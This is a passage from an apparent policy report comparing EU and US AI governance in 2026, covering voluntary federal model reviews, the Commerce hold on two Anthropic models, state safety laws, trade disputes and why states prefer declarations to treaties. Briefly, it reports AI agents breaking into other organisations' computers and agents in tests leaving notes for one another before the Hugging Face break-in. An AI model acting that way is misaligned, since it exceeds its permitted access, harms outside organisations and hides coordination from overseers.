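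2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

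Under the order, the 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports generally described them as the 30 days before public release. Since those partners are supposed to have the model before everyone else, the government could see it well over a month before the public does.

The definition of a covered model is narrow because it depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify. The Commerce Department's standards agency, which houses the testing centre, has only a consultative role. The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming during the 30 days. They can tell the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay the release.

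Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not affect any power that agencies already have under other laws. It is therefore weaker than a ban on agencies imposing such requirements, which is how Defense One describes it.

### The hold on Fable 5

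On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company said the letter ordered it to suspend all access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by "any foreign national", including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

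The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* and Rozenshtein, a law professor, Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods and technology with civilian and military uses. Its regulations let Commerce send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's staff.

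Whether the law reaches as far as the letter did depends on what exactly Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
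- The model's outputs might count if they contained information needed to build or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were failing.
- Use of the model over the internet is the most doubtful basis. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

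The two sides also disputed the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A senior official complained to Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company's chief executive had been unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat.

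Outsiders cannot settle this without the test results, but there is some reason to suspect that the government singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not show that the security concern was invented, but a government worried only about the capability would presumably have asked OpenAI the same questions.

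The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026). No court ruled on whether the restrictions had been lawful. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

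For those 18 days, the United States had something close to a licensing regime for two models, because foreigners needed US approval to use them, as Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains. Earlier the same month, Trump had said he did not intend to create one.

### The unpublished August framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review with developers. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the administration presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, who agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the document.

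Outsiders know about the framework through leaks, many of which are collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though someone familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the government holds the models in high-security environments, logs access in detail, and limits access even for the developer's own employees.

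That last provision is stricter than anything in the June order. Companies use their unreleased models internally, often for months, and most governance proposals have ignored the practice. But a review that starts when a model is almost ready for sale would come too late to address much of the problem. For example, OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

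Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside the framework. This might help American companies that publish their weights, because they avoid the review, or it might hurt them if customers prefer models that the government has checked. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, though a voluntary review would probably not have covered them anyway, since their developers have little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model.

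The secrecy drew complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute said a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" was emerging, and called it more arbitrary than anything Biden had done. On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking for publication, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

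The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models to look harmless on published questions, and attackers could learn which skills matter. These risks do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the way officials choose trusted partners. Those choices determine which companies get the most powerful models early, so competitors have a legitimate interest in knowing how officials make them.

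### The "super intelligence" order and accord

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of a new era. The order has little legal effect. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Researchers normally reserve the term for AI far more capable than people, so the order also makes official American documents harder to compare with those from elsewhere.

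The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day, has more substance. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into outside systems;
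- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar structure. The accord improves on the commitments companies made in Seoul by having an outside auditor check each company, and it covers training as well as release. It also addresses hacking by AI models, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed such incidents. However, its reported terms include no level of risk at which a company must stop, whereas the Seoul text asked each company to set one. The auditor reports to the company's board, not to the government or the public.

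Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Vice President Vance, who had attacked "excessive regulation" in Paris, also welcomed working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord does allow that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

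A news report published the same day cast doubt on self-policing. Basu notes that while OpenAI was presenting new products, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff, months before OpenAI's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. The accord's board committee is meant for this situation, in which staff know about a danger and managers discount it. Whether it would have helped depends on how independent the committee is, which no public authority will check.

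### The state laws

The states have put some of the same ideas into binding law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A company that dropped a safeguard promised in its framework would therefore be breaking the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would have risked only its reputation.

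Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report serious risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments news site The Paypers. The act uses the same $500 million revenue figure and also requires companies to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

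Illinois has gone further in checking on developers. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. Companies made Trump a similar promise in the September accord, but a company that breaks it faces no penalty from an Illinois court until the state's audits become compulsory.

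The three laws together work somewhat like a national standard because all the large American developers do business in these states, and a company is unlikely to write one safety framework for California and a laxer one for Texas. The laws' weakness is their small fines. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category, and negligible for the biggest. None of the three laws requires permission to train or release a model, or limits a model's capabilities.

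In early December 2026, no federal law preempted these acts. The December 2025 order can support lawsuits and pressure on funding, but to win a lawsuit the administration would still have to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The administration's complaint that differing state laws are "inconsistent and costly" has some merit, since a developer already faces two different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But that is a fairly small burden for companies of this size, and the usual remedy for differing state rules is a federal rule to replace them, which the administration has not yet secured.

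### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have drafted possible replacements. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block any that are dangerous. None would override stronger state laws, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their stricter rules.

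| Proposal | Main backer or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat; revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

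The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that could lead to a limit on development, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, several generations of models would appear in that time. An older bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make evaluation compulsory but assign it to the Energy Department. Hawley supported the June order and told reporters that he "would go farther", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

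None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to start again in the next one. As part of her argument for legislation, Trahan told Fortune that she wants civilian officials to oversee AI instead of the national security agencies, so that their work is open to scrutiny.

### Is "looser" still the right word?

Supporters of the American approach think that detailed rules would slow an industry in which the United States leads, and that officials learn more from companies that cooperate than from companies preparing to oppose them. The approach was also quick to set up. The administration went from an executive order to a working review process in about two months, when a statute might have taken years. A voluntary arrangement is also easy to correct if the tests turn out to measure the wrong thing, which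 is quite likely in this field.

The obvious objection is that a voluntary arrangement works worst with the developer that most needs watching, because that developer can decline. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Congressman Don Beyer, a co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, criticised the June order for leaving companies free to release powerful models. A large American company would probably hesitate to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. But the voluntary system then relies on fear of an unpredictable penalty, and companies will find it hard to comply with unwritten standards.

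Observers disagree about where policy has been heading. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes the June order as proof that the administration, after briefly considering licensing, still has "little appetite to regulate". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the same order and in a national security memorandum that followed on 6 June. CSIS is right about formal duties, since at the end of 2026 frontier developers still had no general federal obligation to test their models, report incidents or reduce risks. Klare is also right that officials now want to see the most capable models before release, which they showed little sign of wanting in early 2025.

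Written federal rules are still looser than the EU's, but the government is prepared to use strong powers over AI companies. Commerce made a company disable its leading products with a single unpublished letter, without a hearing or an agreed standard. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to be able to switch models off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. That seems right whether one worries more about dangerous models or about arbitrary officials. Amodei had proposed something similar days before the letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block a model after an outside assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

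The present arrangement is also easy to undo. A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409 on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order, and the accord is not binding. The state laws and the export control statute would survive, though courts have not yet tested how far the statute applies to AI.

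## How far apart are the EU and the US in practice?

The size of the gap depends on what the AI is used for and on which US federal, state or local rules apply. A company releasing a frontier model has broadly similar duties under EU and Californian law, and almost none under US federal law. An employer that screened job applicants with AI in December 2026 faced more AI-specific duties in New York City than in Paris, because the EU had postponed its duties for such employers.

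### Releasing a model that is good at hacking

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model breaks into computer systems better than most professionals, and the company wants to sell access to it in Europe and the United States. The table shows the rules in early December 2026.

| | EU | US federal | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
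| Before release | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, notify the Commission. Binding, in force | Offer the government up to 30 days' access. Voluntary, in force | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on the model. Binding, in force | Publish a safety framework. Binding, pending until 1 January 2027 |
| After a serious incident | Report "without undue delay". Binding, in force. Deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice. Voluntary, in force | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Binding, in force | Report within 72 hours. Binding, pending until 1 January 2027 |
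| Outside checks | The AI Office can test the model. Binding, in force | An external auditor, under the September accord. Voluntary, in force | None required | None required |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, here about $60 million | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

With 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would still have exceeded the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not California's.

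A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report before putting its model on the market, but it does not have to wait for approval. The report describes the model, how the company assessed the model's systemic risks and what it did to reduce them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). In the US, the company can offer the model to the NSA, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the tests are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies for review.

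Suppose that three months after release, criminals use the model to break into a water company and permanently destroy its control systems. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $20 million. The Code gives the developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warns that the Code's criteria for a reportable incident are unclear, so the developer might argue that this one is not reportable.

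California would probably not require a report, because the damage is far below its $1 billion threshold and nobody was hurt. The law also covers some cases in which someone steals the model's weights, the developer loses control of the model, or the model deceives its developer, but none of those happened here. The definition of an incident can therefore matter more than the reporting deadline.

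The federal response would focus on the criminals. Trump's June order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order would place no new duty on the model's developer, though Ropes & Gray warns that companies whose own AI agents enter other people's systems could face greater legal risk.

### Screening job applicants

The second company has offices in Paris and New York City and buys software that ranks applicants by their CVs. All its main duties are binding, but not all of them applied in December 2026.

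| Where | Duty | Binding or voluntary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act rules for high-risk systems, including bias checks and human oversight | Binding | Pending until 2 December 2027 |
| EU | Data protection law restricting important decisions made by software alone | Binding | In force |
| US federal | Civil rights law against discrimination in hiring, whatever tool the employer uses | Binding | In force |
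| California | Employment rules that apply discrimination law to automated tools and require four years of records | Binding | In force |
| Illinois | Notice to applicants, and a ban on AI that discriminates | Binding | In force |
| New York City | An independent bias audit every year, and notice to applicants | Binding | In force |

Until the AI Act's rules take effect, the Paris office must follow general European law on data protection and discrimination, while the New York office must already publish an audit of its software.

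The New York City rule is weaker in practice than its text suggests. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 paper, they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but employers can also decide for themselves that their tool has too little influence on hiring for the law to apply.

Once the EU rules start, the supplier will have to look for bias before selling the software. American federal law mostly applies after an applicant has been rejected. The applicant can sue if a test disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex and the employer cannot show that it is relevant to the job, even if nobody intended to discriminate. But the applicant first has to find out that software was involved. In April 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private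 lawsuits. From 2028 job applicants should therefore be better protected in the EU than in most of the United States, unless the EU postpones the rules again.

### Which differences matter

The EU's rules are likely to last longer than the US ones because of their legal form. Amending the AI Act took eight months and required the agreement of Parliament and the member states, so developers can plan for European duties several years ahead. They can't plan that far ahead for the US federal review process, because a president could drop or tighten it at any time.

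The two systems also protect against different things. The AI Act grew out of EU product safety and fundamental rights law, so it covers both hacking and hiring. US federal policy on frontier models is about national security, which is why the NSA classifies them. Ropes & Gray expects that foreign developers may hesitate to give the NSA an unreleased model, and that their governments may object. That would make it much harder to build an international testing system on the American process.

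The EU and the US have differed less in enforcement than in maximum fines. By early December 2026, the EU had not fined anyone under its rules for general-purpose models. The harshest step either government had taken against a frontier model was the US Commerce Department's letter in June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The EU can impose heavier penalties by a known procedure, but the US acted faster.

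In other respects the EU and the US have moved closer. The EU has delayed some of its strictest rules, and US federal officials now want to examine the most capable models before release. The California and New York laws have much in common with the safety chapter of the EU Code. All three rely on a written safety framework and incident reports, so a large developer can reuse much of its paperwork.

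An international agreement on safety frameworks and incident reports would therefore require little new from the largest companies. But American states cannot sign treaties, so the federal government would have to sign, and it has no such rules of its own.

### The dispute over digital rules

Relations between the EU and the US have been much worse than you would expect from the overlap in their AI rules. The main American complaints are about two other EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), as Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* explains. The DMA restricts how the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, treat their users and competitors.

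Trump has said that such rules are designed to harm American technology and "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", as quoted by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours retaliation. According to *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters, 2026), six of the seven gatekeepers are American. The seventh is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, so the claim about China is wrong. The thresholds depend on size, and most of the biggest platforms are American. Smaller American firms can also benefit when a gatekeeper has to open its services. Luther Lowe of the start-up investor Y Combinator, quoted by LexisNexis, called the administration's position a "betrayal" of "little tech".

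The dispute soon became part of trade policy. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to examine foreign rules that he said discriminated against American technology, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. A trade deal that summer set American tariffs on most EU goods at 15% but left those on steel and aluminium at 50%. In the deal, the two sides promised "to address unjustified digital trade barriers", according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Squares Off With Brussels Over Its Digital Rulebook* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the EU's digital rules had never been part of the talks. The EU probably accepted the phrase because it does not consider its laws unjustified.

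In Brussels in November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to lower steel tariffs in return for a "more balanced" application of the EU's digital rules (Corlin, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied that "the European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

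The threats became more specific on 16 December, when the US Trade Representative's office said it might impose fees or restrictions on European services, in a statement quoted by Transport Topics. The office named companies it could target, including the software firm SAP and France's main AI developer, Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the US, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had overseen the Digital Services Act and the proposal for the AI Act.

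In April 2026 the EU agreed to a "digital dialogue" with the US, but Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) that Brussels could not "give anything that concerns our legislation". In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, and Trump demanded that the EU reverse its fines on American companies. He also announced an investigation under Section 301, a 1974 law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, according to *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026). In October Washington repeated that steel tariffs would stay in place unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO article quoted by Penfrat (2026).

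In November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) proposed Section 301 measures against 14 economies, based on findings about excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules. The proposed tariff on EU goods was 15%, the same as the ceiling in the 2025 deal, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (2026). That suggests the administration was mainly rebuilding its earlier tariffs, after the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that emergency powers did not authorise them.

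### Did American pressure change the AI Act?

The best evidence that US pressure influenced the EU's changes to the AI Act is a Financial Times report from early November 2025, republished in The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). A senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital rules. Officials were also wary of provoking Washington, which could cut off weapons or intelligence for Ukraine. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus less than two weeks later, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived in Brussels five days after that.

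The official confirmed that the two governments had talked, but did not confirm that any American request ended up in the text. The same report describes pressure from technology companies and European groups. The Commission's explanation, in IENE's *EU to Delay 'High Risk' AI Rules Until 2027* (2025), was that "simplification is not deregulation". The missing technical standards also gave the Commission a reason for delay unrelated to Trump.

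In the draft reported by the Financial Times, the Commission considered postponing fines under the transparency rules until August 2027, which would have helped the large, mostly American providers of generative AI. Of these rules, the final law delayed only the requirement to mark AI-generated content, by four months for systems already on the market. The draft also gave high-risk systems a one-year grace period, while the final law delayed the rules for them by 16 months. The concessions to American AI developers shrank and the delay that European manufacturers and employers also wanted grew, which suggests that Washington was not the main influence.

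The EU also got nothing from the US in return for the Omnibus. Lutnick asked for further changes within days of the proposal, and the steel tariffs stayed in place. American pressure probably made the delay easier to propose, but there is little sign that it determined the proposal's content.

Pressure might have more effect on enforcement, where officials have discretion and their decisions are less visible. Küsters tested this for the DMA by comparing official documents from before and after Trump's return to office. Formal enforcement decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 a month to 0.85, while press releases increased. Records of workshops with outside groups fell from twelve to four.

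Those rates work out at about 14 decisions in each period, and the second period was six months longer, so a few more or fewer decisions would change the result considerably. Küsters says the pattern is consistent with political pressure but does not prove it, since the database is selective and the Commission may have moved on to a later phase of its work. The paper also mentions a large Google fine that the Commission had prepared but held back, reportedly after American diplomatic pressure. The Commission fined Google a month after the paper appeared, so the pressure may have delayed enforcement in that case but did not stop it.

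The AI Office is probably more exposed to this kind of pressure than the DMA's enforcers, because it is small, works mostly in private, and has questioned two American companies most closely. Opening formal investigations would be better evidence of its independence than anything in the Omnibus.

### Do EU rules spread to the rest of the world?

If EU rules spread on their own, the world might get common AI standards without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this spread the Brussels effect. *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two ways it can happen. Companies may change the products they sell elsewhere to match EU rules, or other governments may copy the rules into their own law. Writing before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both.

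According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, which draws on Bradford's work, companies are most likely to apply EU rules everywhere when they cannot easily leave the EU market and making a separate version for it would cost too much. The second condition fits some AI rules better than others. A developer normally trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so it can hardly assess the risks of that training only for Europeans, but it can show labels and chatbot notices to EU users alone. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for the duties on systemic risk.

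*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the AI Act in their disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had headquarters outside the EU, and American companies were the largest national group among these. Multiplying the figures shows that this 47% amounts to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample.

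Companies that cite the Act do not necessarily apply it worldwide. Hajdari writes that the companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow it. But many probably do have one, since the Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this reach beyond the EU's borders as a separate effect. An American company that follows the Act for its European customers is obeying the law that applies to those sales. The study provides no evidence that such a company treats customers in Texas or Brazil the same way.

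Some American firms did the opposite with earlier EU rules, challenging them in court or redesigning only their European services, according to the Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* For AI, the signatures on the Code of Practice are better evidence of EU influence than the disclosures, because most leading Western developers accepted specific duties for models they sell worldwide. Meta's refusal to sign shows a company can stay in the EU market without accepting the Code.

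Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, whose two AI laws follow the EU's design but may lack the oversight to make them work. It found similar frameworks only in drafts from Canada and Brazil. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024, and Canada's bill lapsed the next month when its parliament was suspended. Colorado adopted a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

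South Korea and Japan borrowed less from the Act, focusing on innovation and leaving out its stricter requirements, according to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*. South Korea's law has special rules for "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one, but it caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and Japan's law has no fines.

The US has tried to discourage other countries from copying the EU's approach. The US Trade Representative's office said it would treat "other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy" the same way as the EU (quoted in Fortune, 2025). ITIF notes that South Korea promised in its own trade deal not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy. But these threats cannot explain South Korea's choices on AI, because its parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, before Trump returned to office.

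A simpler explanation is that governments wanted AI investment and were not convinced that the Act was a good model. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, argues that exported EU rules hold back innovation in poorer countries. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues more generally that a law has to be good before others will follow it. The EU's delay in applying the high-risk rules also gave other countries less reason to copy them, since in 2026 Europe had not yet tried them itself.

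The similarity between the EU Code and California's law is also weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Both require developers to write safety frameworks, but companies had already promised such frameworks in Seoul in 2024, and several had written them before either text existed. European and Californian lawmakers may have independently turned the same voluntary practice into law.

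## Why do states sign declarations on AI more readily than treaties?

The EU's AI rules are not spreading to other countries on their own, so governments that want common rules have to negotiate them. They have found declarations much easier to negotiate than treaties. By the time India released the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, 86 countries had endorsed it. The first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024. More than two years later, 20 states and the EU had signed it, and only the EU had ratified it.

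### How the summits work

The AI summits have no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no mandate to negotiate law. Each host government chooses the theme, invites the guests and leads drafting of the closing text. The theme has moved from safety to action to impact, and Brookings researchers who attended the Indian summit wondered what would come next.

This makes it easy for unfinished work to be dropped. When France left the risk thresholds promised in Seoul off the Paris summit's agenda, no permanent staff were responsible for restoring them.

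No AI summit has instructed the next one to write a legal instrument, as governments did in the United Nations climate talks. The 1992 climate convention gave its members a secretariat and a yearly conference. At the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments told negotiators to write a legal instrument with emissions targets by 1997, and the result was the Kyoto Protocol.

Every signatory has to accept the summit text, so reluctant governments can influence its wording. The United States reportedly disliked some of the language in France's text and did not sign it. It later signed India's, which left most of that language out. Hosts like to announce a long list of signatories, so they have a reason to drop wording that governments object to.

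But the format is probably not the underlying problem, because governments chose it and could give a summit a negotiating mandate if they wanted a treaty. Treaty talks often run by consensus too. The Council of Europe had a mandate, a secretariat and several years to prepare, and it still produced a treaty with few specific duties. A permanent secretariat might have kept the Seoul thresholds on the agenda, but it could not have made governments accept them.

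### Why states prefer softer promises

In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why states often avoid strict legal commitments. They compared agreements by obligation (whether the promise is legally binding), precision (how exactly it defines what states must do) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it). They called law "hard" if it is strong on all three and "soft" if it is weaker on at least one, so a binding treaty can still be fairly soft if its duties are vague and no court can rule on them.

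The table applies their scheme to three AI texts and, for comparison, to the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

| Text | Legally binding? | Precision | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | No | Very low | None |
| Seoul company commitments | No | Clear steps, but each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | Mostly general principles | A conference of member governments, which can make recommendations |
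| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Bans specific activities and lists chemicals | International inspectors |

Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is often a sensible choice, not just a failed attempt at hard law. States can agree on it more easily and give up less sovereignty. It also helps governments with different aims to compromise, and to cooperate before they fully understand a problem. These advantages apply to AI, where a government that doesn't know what models will be able to do in three years has good reason to avoid a detailed promise about them.

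Hard law makes promises more credible because states face greater consequences for breaking them. This matters most when keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice and each side fears that the others will cheat. Sharing test methods requires little sacrifice, so a voluntary network can manage it. A limit on frontier development would require much more, since a country that held its companies back while others went ahead would lose ground. Soft law therefore suits much of what governments have done on AI so far, but it would be a poor way to limit development.

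Governments mostly keep the treaties they ratify, even without much enforcement, but often because those treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. For this reason, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) warned against taking high compliance as a sign that cooperation was going well, as some scholars did in the 1990s. A better measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Good compliance with the New Delhi declaration would be almost no evidence of depth, since a government could hardly violate it.

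Agreements tend to require less of their members as more states join. Suppose five states are negotiating a deadline for AI developers to report serious incidents. The shortest deadlines that four of them would accept are 2, 5, 15 and 30 days, and the fifth wants no deadline. If all five have to agree, there will be no deadline. Without the fifth state, the other four can agree on 30 days, and the three keenest can agree on 15.

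States might get around this by starting with only a few members. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) explains why states might admit members in sequence, according to their preferences. In the example, the three keenest states could set the 15-day deadline first and let the others join when they were ready to accept something close to it. A treaty can also let its members take on different duties. World trade rules partly work like this, because each country negotiates its own maximum tariffs.

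Starting with an agreement among a few countries is attractive now that large global forums face what the Carnegie Endowment calls "a crisis of effectiveness". This would work well for rules on how governments use AI, but much less well for frontier models, because a strict agreement among countries without leading developers would restrict almost no frontier developers.

### The two-thirds vote in the US Senate

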